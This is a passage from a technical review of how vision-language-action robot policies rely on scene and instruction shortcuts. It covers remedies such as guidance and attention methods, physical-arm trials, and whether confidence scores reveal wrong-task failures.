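In reinforcement learning, a policy attempts tasks itself, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. The policy can discover motions that no person demonstrated, so it might overcome the limits of the demonstrations. Chen, Hou and colleagues trained three versions of π0.5 this way for 40 epochs, rewarding success on the original LIBERO instructions and scenes.

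Success during training rose from about 80% to 88%, but the standard policy's scores on swaps and changed tasks all stayed within 4 points of their starting values. The shortcut account predicts this, because a remembered motion earns the full reward as long as the objects stay where they were. The ECT policies kept their lead on swaps in every suite, though the lead shrank on Long. The experiment used one run per policy and didn't reward success in rearranged scenes, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning in general can't help.

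### Rewarding a link between action and instruction

*LangForce* keeps the existing demonstrations and changes the training objective. Lian and colleagues try to increase the logarithm of the ratio p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v) from their Bayesian account:

log π(a | v, ℓ) − log p(a | v) = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

To estimate the two sides, LangForce adds 64 learned tokens, called action queries, to the vision-language model, and the action network reads only these. Each token can attend only to earlier ones. In one pass, the queries come after the images but before the instruction, so they can learn only what the arm usually does in that scene. In the other, they come after both. Training combines the action errors from the two passes with the log-ratio:

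loss = 0.7 · (error with instruction) + 0.3 · (error without instruction) − 0.1 · (log-ratio)

At run time, the robot uses only the pass with the instruction. Average success rose from 55.2% to 66.5% in SimplerEnv and from 47.8% to 52.6% on the 24 RoboCasa tasks. Adding the queries without the new objective gave 57.5% in SimplerEnv, so most of the gain there comes from the objective.

It is less clear that the objective works for the reason given. In practice, the log-ratio measures how much better the model predicts the instruction from the images plus the queries of the image-only pass than from the images alone. Those queries are computed from the images, so they add no information about the instruction beyond what the images contain. With a perfect predictor, the log-ratio would therefore be zero whatever the policy did.

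The extra practice at predicting text may also help by preserving the model's language abilities. In an example from Lian and colleagues, the baseline answered a mathematics question with gibberish after robot training, but the LangForce model could still solve it. Both benchmarks also measure ordinary success, and neither tests the model on a different task in a familiar scene, so the scores don't separately measure how well it uses language. They do show a better policy, though it still fails a third of the time in SimplerEnv and almost half the time in RoboCasa.

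### Protecting the pretrained model

A related explanation is that fine-tuning damages what the vision-language model learned before robot training. In 2025, Danny Driess and colleagues proposed a countermeasure called knowledge insulation. The action expert still takes input from the vision-language model, but the gradients from its training (the signals that adjust a network's weights) don't flow back into that model. LangForce does this in part, by keeping the gradients of the image-only action error out of the vision-language model.

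Chen, Hou and colleagues' standard policy tests this explanation because its language model was frozen, so it couldn't lose anything during fine-tuning. The policy still averaged only 36% on swaps and 21% on changed tasks, against 95% on familiar ones. Protecting the language model during fine-tuning is therefore not enough to prevent shortcuts.

Freezing the language model may still help. The official π0.5, whose language model was trained along with the rest, averages 27% on swaps. With full ECT, the average is 59% if the language model is frozen and 44% if it is not. However, the official policy scores 53% on Spatial's changed tasks, against 22% for the frozen version. The training recipes were not matched, so freezing may not be responsible for all of these differences. Gerigk and colleagues, citing the LIBERO-Para study, note that freezing the pretrained model can reduce task performance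 without improving generalisation to new wording.

### Making visual cues unreliable

Gerigk and colleagues' task scrubbing makes the visual shortcut harder to learn. During training, a small classifier tries to identify the task from the image tokens. The classifier learns normally, but software reverses its gradients before they reach the visual part of the policy, so the image features keep changing in ways that make the classifier fail. The total loss is

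L = L(action) + w · L(task classification)

where w controls the strength of the effect. The instruction stays the same while the visual clue keeps shifting, so the policy should come to rely on the instruction.

The researchers tested this in their swapped-viewpoint experiment with two Spatial tasks. The table gives averages over three training runs, before and after scrubbing.

| Policy | Success with viewpoints swapped | Attempts the viewpoint's task | Success with original pairings |
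|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

Scrubbing eliminated the shortcut in π0, but success with swapped viewpoints remained 21 points below normal. After scrubbing, SmolVLA succeeded almost as often with swapped viewpoints as with normal ones. But SmolVLA had never followed the viewpoint, so scrubbing must also help with something else, such as controlling the arm from an unfamiliar angle. For π0.5, scrubbing worked in two of three runs and reduced normal success by 21 points. In a second simulator, where the background colour revealed the task, scrubbing raised π0.5's success with mismatched backgrounds from 0% to 39% but cut normal success from 97% to 57%.

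Probes trained afterwards could still identify the task from the image features. So a policy can stop following a cue when something else is easier to use, even though its features still contain the information.

Gerigk and colleagues chose *w* for each policy partly by its success on the swapped combinations, which probably makes the results look better than they would if the shortcut were unknown. With only two tasks, a policy can also succeed by using the instruction to recall one of two motions. Scrubbing addresses the scene shortcut but does not discourage an instruction shortcut.

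The researchers also tried a more direct method, penalising attention from the action tokens to the images. This gave language more than 90% of the measured influence in every model, but π0 still followed the viewpoint in 68% of swapped episodes and π0.5 in 79%.

### Amplifying the instruction at run time

Some remedies leave the trained policy alone and change its predictions as it runs. Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), by Fang and colleagues, assumes that the instruction pulls the arm in the right direction but too weakly. It predicts one action chunk with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerates the difference:

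guided action = (action without) + ω · [(action with) − (action without)]

Suppose the hand would move 2 cm left without an instruction and 1 cm left when asked for the butter, which is on the right. The instruction has shifted the movement 1 cm to the right, and ω multiplies that shift. Setting ω to 1 gives the policy's usual action, and setting it to 3 gives −2 + 3 · 1 = +1, or 1 cm to the right. Fang and colleagues used 1.5 for the π models and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, because larger values made the arm less accurate.

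The action predicted without an instruction can come from the same policy with the text removed, which requires no training, or from a separate model trained only on images. The table shows results on LIBERO-CF, where the instruction specifies a new task in a familiar scene.

| Policy | Completes request: no guidance → same policy → image-only model | Completes training task: no guidance → same policy → image-only model |
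|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% → 0.9% → 2.1% | 78.6% → 76.3% → 41.0% |
| π0 | 9.6% → 9.6% → 10.4% | 45.0% → 27.6% → 25.8% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% → 16.8% → 21.7% | 60.9% → 43.5% → 36.2% |

CAG is much better at stopping the old task than at producing the new one. For OpenVLA-OFT, the image-only model cuts completions of the old task by 38 points but raises completions of the requested task by fewer than 2. If the instruction's weak influence were the only problem, the arm should have finished the requested task more often. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance can't create a skill the policy lacks.

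A variant of guidance that works well in image generation failed here. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 with the instruction randomly removed from some examples, so that one network could predict actions both with and without it. On tasks involving former background objects, this network succeeded 3.7% of the time with guidance, compared with 24.4% for the original policy without guidance. Training on examples without instructions probably taught the network that the scene was enough to determine the action, as it is in most of LIBERO.

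### Moving attention between words

Instruction-Guided Attention Recalibration (IGAR), by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, changes attention inside the network. It looks for attention sinks, tokens with extreme activations that draw a lot of attention whatever they mean. In selected parts of the network, it reduces the attention paid to sinks in the text to 60% of its original value and shares out the rest among the other text tokens:

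freed attention = 0.4 · (total attention on text sinks)

new weight of token j = old weight of j + (freed attention) · (old weight of j) / (total weight of non-sink text tokens)

If the text sinks hold 0.10 of an action token's attention, IGAR leaves them 0.06 and divides the remaining 0.04 among the other words. This formula takes no attention from the images, although Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the problem to images crowding out language. For π0, they used a contrastive version.

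IGAR was tested with contradictory instructions, and it counted as an improvement when the robot no longer completed the original task. When the instruction gave an impossible position in the Goal suite, completion of the original task fell from 76.4% to 36.4% for π0 and from 90.2% to 58.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, but rose from 93.6% to 96.2% for π0.5. On Spatial and Object, all three policies still completed the original task in 76 to 99.6% of rollouts. Average success with normal instructions changed by no more than 1.5 points.

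A policy can fail at the original task because it has detected the contradiction or because the altered attention makes it more sensitive to odd wording. The test can't distinguish between these causes, and it never includes an instruction for a different task that the robot could do. Two of the policies show a larger effect on Goal, which makes sense because they depend on the words there. π0.5 shows almost no effect, which fits the masking results, in which it hardly needed its action tokens to attend to the text on familiar tasks.

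### When the instruction carries the shortcut

CAG and IGAR treat the instruction as a single influence that is too weak. In masking experiments on π0.5, Zhang, Li and colleagues found that the instruction has two influences, which oppose each other after an object moves. In that case, amplifying the whole instruction also amplifies the wrong influence.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can make the error worse. Let +1 be a step toward the moved object and −1 a step toward its old place. With no instruction, the policy predicts 0. With the instruction, the image route contributes +1 and the direct route −2, so the policy predicts −1. CAG with ω = 1.5 gives 0 + 1.5 · (−1) = −1.5, which sends the arm toward the old place faster.

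Zhang, Li and colleagues' Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG) adjusts the two influences separately. At each step of flow matching, it computes the predicted direction *v* three times: once normally, once with the main camera's image tokens blocked from attending to the object names, and once with the action tokens blocked from attending to the instruction.

grounding effect *g* = v − v(image tokens cannot read names)

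direct effect *d* = v − v(action tokens cannot read instruction)

guided direction = v + a · g − b · d

In the example, a = b = 1 gives −1 + 1 − (−2) = +2, toward the object. In a real network, the two effects don't simply add up. The researchers used a = 5 and b = 1, which removes the direct effect completely and strengthens the grounding effect. The method needs no training and no outside information about where the object is.

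The table compares PSG with training-free CAG on the same π0.5 checkpoint. It also includes RSS, a trained method that, like CAG, uses a prediction made without the instruction as its reference. The swap and changed-task averages cover Spatial, Object and Goal.

| Method | Familiar tasks | Swap, Object | Swap, Goal | Swap, Spatial | Swap, average | Changed task, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
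| π0.5 alone | 96.7% | 16.6% | 33.2% | 45.2% | 31.7% | 29.6% |
| With CAG | 87.7% | 16.4% | 26.6% | 45.8% | 29.6% | 32.1% |
| With PSG | 95.2% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 52.4% | 44.7% | 34.3% |
| RSS | 96.6% | 54.8% | 30.2% | 53.2% | 46.1% | 37.1% |

PSG more than doubled success on swapped Object scenes but lowered success on familiar tasks by 1.5 points. CAG lowered success on familiar tasks by 9 points and didn't help with swaps overall. After the alphabet soup was moved, π0.5 reached it in 21 of 50 episodes without CAG, but in only 5 with it. Most of the other grasps landed on the butter, which was now where the soup had been. The account of two opposing influences predicts this. However, CAG improved reaching for the orange juice, so amplifying the whole instruction doesn't always strengthen the shortcut.

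The gains also depended on whether π0.5 could link a name to an object. PSG helped with the soup and the butter, where the name's attention follows the object, but not with the BBQ sauce, where it doesn't. With the milk, the arm reached the moved carton in 46 of 50 episodes, up from 0. The policy could evidently reach that far, though it never did so without PSG.

RSS did slightly better than PSG on average and much better on Object, which complicates the argument against using the whole instruction. RSS's training may have changed what the instruction contributes, so that amplifying the instruction no longer reinforces the remembered place. PSG's settings were also chosen partly on starting states that reappear in the evaluation, though these were a minority.

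Even with PSG, π0.5 does about 50 points worse on swaps than on familiar tasks. The arm reached half of the Goal objects that had moved more than 30 cm. It reached 81% of them when the researchers replaced the grounding effect with a push in the true direction of the object. Much of the remaining failure at that distance therefore occurs because the grounding signal is too weak or imprecise, and some of it has other causes.

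On LIBERO-CF, where the objects stay in place and the request changes, CAG and PSG perform almost equally well. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' tests on three of its suites, π0.5 alone completed 12.3% of requests, compared with 17.9% with CAG and 18.2% with PSG. Separating the two influences helps most when an object has moved, which is when they conflict most directly.

### Corrections that carry no target

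PSG's correction changes with the camera image. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) found in *What Can One Sentence Fix?* that a fixed correction is more limited. In their study, a person watches a policy fail and then gives a correction such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model turns the sentence into a brief offset to the robot's movement, and the policy controls the rest. The offset can deepen a shallow grasp, but it can't specify which bowl the person meant.

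An annotator sorted the failures of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on 90 further LIBERO tasks. In about 72% of the failing instructions, the policy had misunderstood the request or picked the wrong object. In 22 to 23%, it reached the right target but misjudged the movement. Corrections for misjudged movement recovered 33 of 328 failures on these tasks, or about half of the failures of that kind. Kwon and colleagues wrote no simulation corrections for the other kinds, so the simulation doesn't test their claim that corrections can't fix them. Still, the proportions suggest that better control of the arm would not fix most of these failures.

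### Telling or training a policy to stay still

The simplest remedy for unwanted movement is to tell the model not to move. Jang and colleagues tried this on six checkpoints by starting the instruction with "if no task is given do not move". When the rest of the instruction was empty or meaningless, none of the six stayed still in any episode, and three completed unrequested tasks more often than they did without the added words.

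The sentence also interfered with real requests. Success on the usual Goal instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0% for SmolVLA and from 95.5% to 82.0% for Fast-WAM, while π0.5 stayed at 96.0%. The extra words changed which task most of the policies performed, but never kept them from starting one. OpenVLA had responded similarly to prohibitions, using the other words in the prohibition to pick a task.

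No demonstration shows a robot waiting, so Jang and colleagues also added that behaviour to the training data. While fine-tuning GR00T N1.7, they replaced 15% of the instructions with empty text, neutral sentences or random letters, and made holding still the correct action in those cases. They trained three versions that differed only in random seed.

None of the three versions completed a task in 1,800 episodes with an empty instruction, "do something" or "xxx", and their success rates with normal instructions stayed between 91.5% and 95.0%. Keeping the arm still was harder because small movements added up over 300 steps. Depending on the input, one version kept the arm within 5 cm of its starting point in 87.5 to 100% of episodes, while another did so in as few as 1%.

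When the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene, all three versions moved every time and completed one of the ordinary tasks in 66 to 70% of episodes. The version without this training completed one in 63.5%. The added examples taught the policy to recognise text that doesn't look like a task, but none included a well-formed request that the robot should decline. As with the black bowl in the ECT data, the policy learned only the distinction that the new examples required.

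## Evidence from physical robots

Physical trials are slow because someone has to reset the objects after each one. Researchers who run hundreds of simulated rollouts often run only ten per instruction on a real arm, which is enough to detect only large effects. A policy with a true success rate of 50% will score between 2 and 8 out of 10 in about 98% of such tests. The trials described here also used laboratory setups, so they can show that an error occurs on hardware but not how often a robot in a home or factory would make it.

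Shortcuts also occur outside simulation. Jiang and colleagues found that on a physical arm, π0.5 and GR00T usually reached for the scene's original item, as they did in the LIBERO simulations. Other teams have found related errors on other arms, along with many failures unrelated to language.

### The same number of demonstrations in one layout or four

Chen, Hou and colleagues tested their explanation of shortcuts on a UR5e arm. A box and four objects stood on the table: a coke can, a coffee can, a milk candy and a purple cube. The researchers guided the arm by hand to record demonstrations of picking up each object and putting it in the box.

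The researchers trained three versions of π0.5 on 400 demonstrations each. The first version's demonstrations all came from a single layout, with 100 for each object. The other two versions used 25 demonstrations per object in each of four layouts: the original and its mirror images from front to back, from left to right, and both ways. One of these two also used the paired training from ECT.

| Test | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, paired training |
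|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar positions | 40/40 | 37/40 | 37/40 |
| Reworded instruction | 19/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| New colour for the coffee can or box | 9/10 | 9/10 | 10/10 |
| Familiar objects at unseen positions | 3/40 | 30/40 | 35/40 |
| Unfamiliar can at unseen positions | 0/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 |
| Coke and coffee cans trade places | 4/20 | 12/14 | 20/20 |

Like policies in LIBERO, the one-layout policy succeeds almost every time after a nuisance change and rarely after a counterfactual one. The difference between 3 and 30 successes in 40 trials is far too large to be due to chance.

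All four instructions share a scene in the one-layout data, as the tasks in LIBERO-Goal do. The policy's perfect score at familiar positions therefore shows that it used the instruction to choose an object. Its failures at unseen positions could come from an instruction shortcut, or from finding the object but being unable to reach it there. Swapping the two cans helps to separate these explanations, because the policy had already practised reaching both positions. It still succeeded in only 4 of 20 trials, so a lack of reaching skill is a less likely cause.

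One of the mirrored layouts matched the swapped arrangement, so for the swap test the researchers replaced each of the two four-layout policies with a version trained the same way but without that layout. The advantage of varied layouts therefore doesn't depend on demonstrations of the test arrangement.

Adding more demonstrations from the same layout didn't provide the same benefit. A policy trained on 100 demonstrations from the single layout succeeded in 1 of 50 trials at unseen positions, counting familiar and unfamiliar objects together, compared with 3 of 50 for the policy trained on all 400.

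The benefit of paired training is less certain. Successes rose from 30 to 35 at unseen positions and from 12 of 14 to 20 of 20 on the swap, but neither rise is large enough to rule out chance. The mirrored layouts also spread the objects over more of the table, so an unseen position was more likely to be near a demonstrated one. Some of the improvement may come from that wider coverage rather than from better use of the object's name.

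### Which object the arm goes for

In their physical trials of CAG, Fang and colleagues recorded whether the arm succeeded and which object it reached for. They used a Franka Research 3 arm and scenes with three possible requests. For most scenes, they fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one request and one demonstration of each of the other two.

The table covers the less practised requests in four scenes, with ten trials each. CAG here uses a separate image-only model.

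| Request (practised request) | π0.5 goes for requested object | π0.5 goes for practised object | π0.5 succeeds | With CAG, goes for requested object | With CAG, succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprite (Coke) | 10 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Fanta (Coke) | 9 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| Mustard (tape) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Pringles (tape) | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Left cup (middle cup) | 2 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
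| Right cup (middle cup) | 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Can on plate (can on table) | 8 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Can in bowl (can on table) | 5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Total out of 80 | 51 | 19 | 31 | 60 | 45 |

π0.5 showed the clearest shortcut with three identical white cups. When Fang and colleagues asked for the left or right cup, it went for the middle one in 15 of 20 trials. It made this kind of mistake only once in 20 trials with the drinks cans, which have the same shape but different labels. The policy could evidently connect a drink's name to its can, but had much more trouble with "left" and "right".

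Some of the other errors don't fit a scene shortcut. When asked for the corn can in the bowl, the arm reached for the can on the plate in half the trials and never for the practised can on the table. When asked for the Pringles, it reached for them in eight trials but picked them up in only two, so most of the failures on that task happened after it had chosen the right object.

CAG raised the number of successes from 31 to 45. The number of trials in which the arm went for the requested object rose only from 51 to 60, which could be chance. Part of the benefit therefore came from completing the task more often after choosing the right object. CAG added only one correct choice for each of the two cup requests, where π0.5 tended most strongly to repeat the practised task. It also raised the time to compute an action chunk from 80 to about 133 milliseconds.

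Adding a few demonstrations had a larger effect. Fang and colleagues retrained the policy with zero, one or two demonstrations of each less practised task, while keeping 20 demonstrations of the practised one. The table combines four tasks: picking up the left or right cup, and putting a cup on a plate or in a basket.

| Demonstrations of each less practised task | π0.5 succeeds | With CAG |
|---|---|---|
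| 0 | 3/40 | 8/40 |
| 1 | 8/40 | 20/40 |
| 2 | 22/40 | 30/40 |

With no demonstrations, the policy succeeded only at putting the cup on the plate, with or without CAG. With two demonstrations, it succeeded in more than half its trials, even though the practised task had ten times as many. This supports the missing-data explanation, though the new demonstrations also taught movements that the arm may have lacked.

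Longer tasks produced a similar error. After training π0.5 to put an apple and then a banana on a tray, the researchers asked for the reverse order, but the arm often started with the apple. When they asked only for the apple, it frequently added the banana too. The policy had learned a sequence and tended to complete it even when asked for only part of it.

### Contradictory requests and misleading backgrounds

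Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested their attention method, IGAR, on a Franka arm controlled by π0. The task was to put a blue cube in an open drawer. When they changed the instruction to name a cube that wasn't there or an impossible position, π0 often put the blue cube in the drawer anyway. With IGAR, the arm hovered or closed its gripper on nothing.

As in simulation, the demonstration doesn't show whether the policy detected the contradiction or the altered attention disrupted its movements. It covers one task and has no trial counts, so it adds little to the simulated results. But it does show that IGAR can change a physical arm's behaviour while still allowing it to follow the normal instruction.

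The earlier camera-swap trials with a tissue bag and a snack bag are stronger evidence of a visual shortcut on hardware. The same study also trained π0 to put a banana on a plate, using only the left camera and a yellow tablecloth, and to put a watermelon on a plate, using only the right camera and a bare table. Both fruits were then placed on the table, and π0 was asked for the one that had not been paired with that camera and background in training.

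The policy's shortcut score was 0.8 out of 1. It fell to 0.25 after the researchers edited the training images so that each fruit also appeared in the other's setting. Each condition had only ten trials. The camera and background changed together, so the result doesn't show which cue mattered more. Each original demonstration contained only one fruit, so the policy never had to choose between two in those recordings.

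### The wrong block in every trial

Policies that have not been fine-tuned on a small local dataset can also choose the wrong object. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, Chan and Kao (2026) used a version of π0-FAST trained on the DROID dataset, with no further training. They placed a blue cube, a green cube, a longer blue block and a longer green block around a bowl. When they asked for the green cube or the longer blue block, the arm picked up the wrong object every time.

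Either a preference for certain blocks or difficulty combining a colour with a shape would explain this. In both cases, the arm could grasp and place a block, so the problem was block selection. Chan and Kao confirmed this by redirecting the movement without changing the instruction or the network.

Their method relies on how π0-FAST represents an action chunk. For each joint, software converts the sequence of movements aₜ into frequency coefficients:

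coefficient *k* = sum over *t* of aₜ · cos[π · (t + ½) · k / H]

H is the number of steps in the chunk, here ten, and *t* runs from 0 to H − 1. When *k* is 0, every cosine equals 1, so the coefficient is the sum of the movements. It describes the overall motion, while coefficients with larger *k* describe finer changes. The software orders the coefficients from coarse to fine and compresses them into tokens, so the first tokens largely determine where the arm goes.

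A person steers the arm by pressing a key for a direction. Software converts that direction into action tokens, which replace the first few tokens of the chunk. The policy then generates the rest from the replacements, the images and the instruction. With this help, the arm picked up the correct block in every trial of both failed requests. Fewer than a quarter of the tokens needed replacing.

A separate test shows that the target object is determined early in the chunk. The researchers asked for "the block" without specifying which of four they meant, then tried to steer the arm toward each one by replacing tokens. Replacing one early token sent the arm to the intended block in 38% of trials, and replacing two did so in every trial. When they replaced later tokens instead, the arm still put a block in the bowl, but it was less likely to be the intended one.

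The person supplies the missing information about where to go, so this correction doesn't make the policy understand the instruction. The person can keep steering until the arm reaches the right block, whereas the brief movement corrections that Kwon and colleagues tested could not redirect the arm to a new target.

Chan and Kao also had seven people steer the arm through two household tasks. With steering, success rose from 10.0% to 72.5% for putting a banana in a drawer and closing it, and from 16.7% to 93.8% for swapping objects. Both tasks require several steps, so misunderstood instructions are not necessarily the cause of the low scores without steering.

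### Two tasks in one instruction

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, tested whether π0.5 could carry out two familiar tasks in a row: putting named objects in a storage box and closing it, and putting an object on a plate. They fine-tuned the policy on 30 demonstrations of each task, with varied instructions and layouts, and tested it on an Agilex robot with a Piper arm.

The policy could do each task separately, succeeding in 16 of 20 storage trials and 27 of 30 plate trials with familiar objects. When the researchers gave the instructions one at a time, new wording barely lowered its success rate, even if they swapped the tasks' objects, for example by asking for the pepper in the box and the tea bag on the plate.

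That success is important evidence that π0.5 does not always fall back on the original task. After Xu and colleagues varied the layouts in their demonstrations, the policy could combine familiar objects and destinations in new ways. Varied layouts also prevented most of the failures on the UR5e.

The policy failed all 20 trials in which a single instruction contained both tasks. One such instruction was to put a red tea bag in the box, close the box and then put a pepper on a blue plate. Xu and colleagues classified every failure as a language error. In 12 trials, the policy carried out the wrong task or switched tasks at the wrong time. In the other 8, it did the right task but chose the wrong object or target.

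In one typical failure, the arm put the objects for both tasks in the storage box and then stopped. This could happen if the policy matched the combined instruction to the nearest one from training. The storage demonstrations used different lists of objects, so the policy may have treated the pepper as another item on the list. But the length of the combined instruction could also explain the failure, because some policies fail in simulation when irrelevant words make an instruction longer.

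π0.5 succeeded in none of 20 trials, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 17%, so it may occasionally follow such instructions. It is clearly worse at them than the researchers' own policy, which succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. That policy learns movements from images alone before it learns to use language. Its success shows that one instruction can work for both tasks, but the two policies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any single feature.

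With unfamiliar objects, the errors were more varied. π0.5 succeeded in 11 of 20 plate trials when only the object was new and 16 of 40 when the object, container and background were all new. It sometimes grasped the wrong object and sometimes failed to grip the right one. When another object was already on the plate, the arm often didn't move. Xu and colleagues suggest that the policy treated the task as already finished, which would mean that it relied more on whether the plate was occupied than on which object was there.

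### Failures of execution

*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) compares four existing policies on a low-cost arm with loose joints and imprecise motors. Yu and Qiu recorded 100 demonstrations of each of four tasks and ran each policy 20 times on each task, for 320 trials in all. One of the policies, ACT, learns by imitation without vision-language pretraining.

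| Policy | Move a pen | Sort blocks by colour | Pack several snacks | Put a pen in a holder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 95% | 10% | 55% | 65% | 56.25% |
| Wall-X | 95% | 0% | 30% | 80% | 51.25% |
| ACT | 75% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 33.75% |
| SmolVLA | 70% | 5% | 10% | 45% | 32.5% |

Yu and Qiu recorded an unstable grasp in all 18 of π0.5's failed trials on a colour-sorting task, in which the robot has to put the pink block on a plate and remove the others. In 17 of them, the arm also repeated movements without making progress. The policy may have misunderstood the instruction and chosen the wrong block in some trials, but these labels don't show how often.

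Across all four tasks, π0.5 failed in 35 trials. Unstable grasps occurred in 32 of those trials and repeated movements in 32. In 16, the researchers recorded a "state mismatch", in which the policy continues as if an earlier step had worked, for instance by moving to the box after failing to pick anything up. They group this with semantic failures, but it can occur without a misunderstood instruction. Their method calls for one main label per failure, but the reported labels overlap, so the counts don't show what share of failures was due to each cause.

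The study was also not designed to detect the two shortcuts. Yu and Qiu fine-tuned each policy on each task separately, with a fixed instruction, so a policy could ignore the instruction and still succeed. ACT averaged slightly higher than SmolVLA, which is consistent with this, since the tasks gave a language-trained policy little opportunity to benefit from understanding instructions.

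## Whether the policy's confidence reveals the error

A lost grip or a repeated movement gives an observer some warning, but when an arm smoothly fetches the wrong object, any warning has to come from another source, such as the policy's confidence. Most confidence scores measure how certain the policy is of its next movement, so a policy that relies on a shortcut can score high even when that movement doesn't belong to the requested task.

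In scene 1 of the paired toy dataset, a network with a scene shortcut gives the reach toward the soup a probability of 1, even if someone asks for the butter. A network with an instruction shortcut gives the same probability to the reach toward the soup's old position after the objects swap positions.

Real networks may be less certain than this. After a swap, π0.5's two routes from the instruction to the arm lead to different places, and the conflict could make its predictions vary more. Researchers therefore have to measure whether confidence falls when the arm does the wrong task.

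### Token probabilities and repeated samples

For policies that predict action tokens, Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, average the probabilities of the tokens the policy selects:

confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_D) / D

D is the number of tokens in one movement, which is seven for OpenVLA. If six tokens have a probability of 0.9 and the seventh has 0.2, the confidence is their average, 0.8. Taking the minimum instead would give 0.2.

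Another common score is entropy, which is calculated from the probabilities of all 256 possible tokens for each number. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and its neighbour has 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits, compared with 8 bits when all the tokens are equally likely. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses the average and highest entropy across a movement's tokens as baselines for its own monitor.

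Each of these scores describes a single step, so a monitor has to combine them over a rollout. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) includes a running average among its baselines. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) warns against averaging entropy over a whole rollout, because entropy is also high at harmless moments in successful rollouts, such as during small adjustments.

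Flow-matching policies give no token probabilities, so a monitor can instead draw several action chunks from different starting noise and measure how much they vary. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors and drew 32 samples at a time for this kind of score, which was too slow to do while the robot moved. Methods that need less computation compare successive chunks or examine the network's internal activations.

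All these measures depend on the policy's predictions given its inputs. If every sampled chunk heads for the same wrong tin, the samples agree and the confidence is high.

### Calibration error

A policy is calibrated if it succeeds in 80% of the rollouts for which it reports 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. To estimate the calibration error, researchers sort rollouts into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its success rate:

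calibration error = sum over bins of (share of rollouts in bin) · |success rate − average confidence|

In an invented example, a policy attempts 100 familiar tasks and then 100 with the objects' positions swapped. Its confidence is the same on both sets because it assigns the same probability to its memorized motions wherever the objects are.

| Confidence | Rollouts in each test | Successes, familiar tasks | Successes, swapped objects |
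|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 15 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 35 | 15 |

The calibration error is zero on the familiar tasks, but after the swap it is 0.5 · |0.3 − 0.9| + 0.5 · |0.3 − 0.7| = 0.5. Good calibration on one set of tasks therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on another.

An engineer could bring the calibration error back to zero by collecting outcomes from the swapped scenes and replacing both confidence values with 0.3. But every rollout would then have the same score, so the score couldn't be used to tell which ones were about to fail. A monitor must also rank failures above successes. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

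### How confidence performs on ordinary failures

Zollo and Zemel tested four fine-tuned policies that predict tokens: OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA. They ran the policies on simulated tasks and mainly used each policy's confidence before its first movement, when a warning would be most useful. The relationship between success and calibration varied between models, so a more successful policy was not always better calibrated.

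They also found that the policy was systematically overconfident about some parts of a movement and underconfident about others. Nearly every demonstration opens or closes the gripper, for example, but few turn the wrist much. They therefore corrected the confidence for each of a movement's numbers separately with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw confidence to observed success.

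Their other remedy was to average the policy's confidence over several rewordings of the instruction. This consistently reduced calibration error, but rewording doesn't change the task. A policy that retrieves the same wrong motion for every wording would still have a high average confidence.

Zollo and Zemel use token probability as a sign of success. They assume, and set out to test, that policies tend to succeed in familiar states, where they assign high probability to their actions. Shortcuts are the obvious exception, since the scene and the motion can both be familiar while the policy performs the wrong task.

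Raw confidence can be useless even for identifying ordinary failures. In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) ran OpenVLA on 500 combinations of task and starting state from LIBERO's Long suite. The policy succeeded on 58 of the 100 combinations reserved for testing. A score based on its least confident token had an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

Godwin then adjusted the policy so that its confidence would reflect outcomes. Training compared moments from successful and failed rollouts of the same task, at similar fractions of the way through. With c⁺ for the average token confidence in the success and c⁻ for that in the failure, the loss was

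loss = [max(0, 0.2 − c⁺ + c⁻)]²

If c⁺ is 0.6 and c⁻ is 0.5, the loss is 0.01. The loss is zero when c⁺ exceeds c⁻ by at least 0.2. Across three training runs, the average AUROC rose to 0.74. The least-confident-token score also rose, to 0.73, so the change was not simply due to a different summary.

The adjusted policies succeeded slightly less often, in 55% of test rollouts on average. A linear probe on the unchanged policy's activations reached an AUROC of 0.64 without affecting the policy's movements, and the test was too small to establish that the adjusted confidence was better than the probe's output. Godwin didn't test changed scenes or instructions. The study shows that training can make a policy's confidence a better warning of failure on familiar tasks, but it doesn't show that confidence can reveal when a policy performs the wrong task well.

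### Familiarity as a substitute for confidence

*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score that also works for flow-matching policies. It measures how closely the policy's internal activations resemble those from successful demonstrations. Each recorded moment gets a random list of +1s and −1s, and a small network learns to predict that list from the activations.

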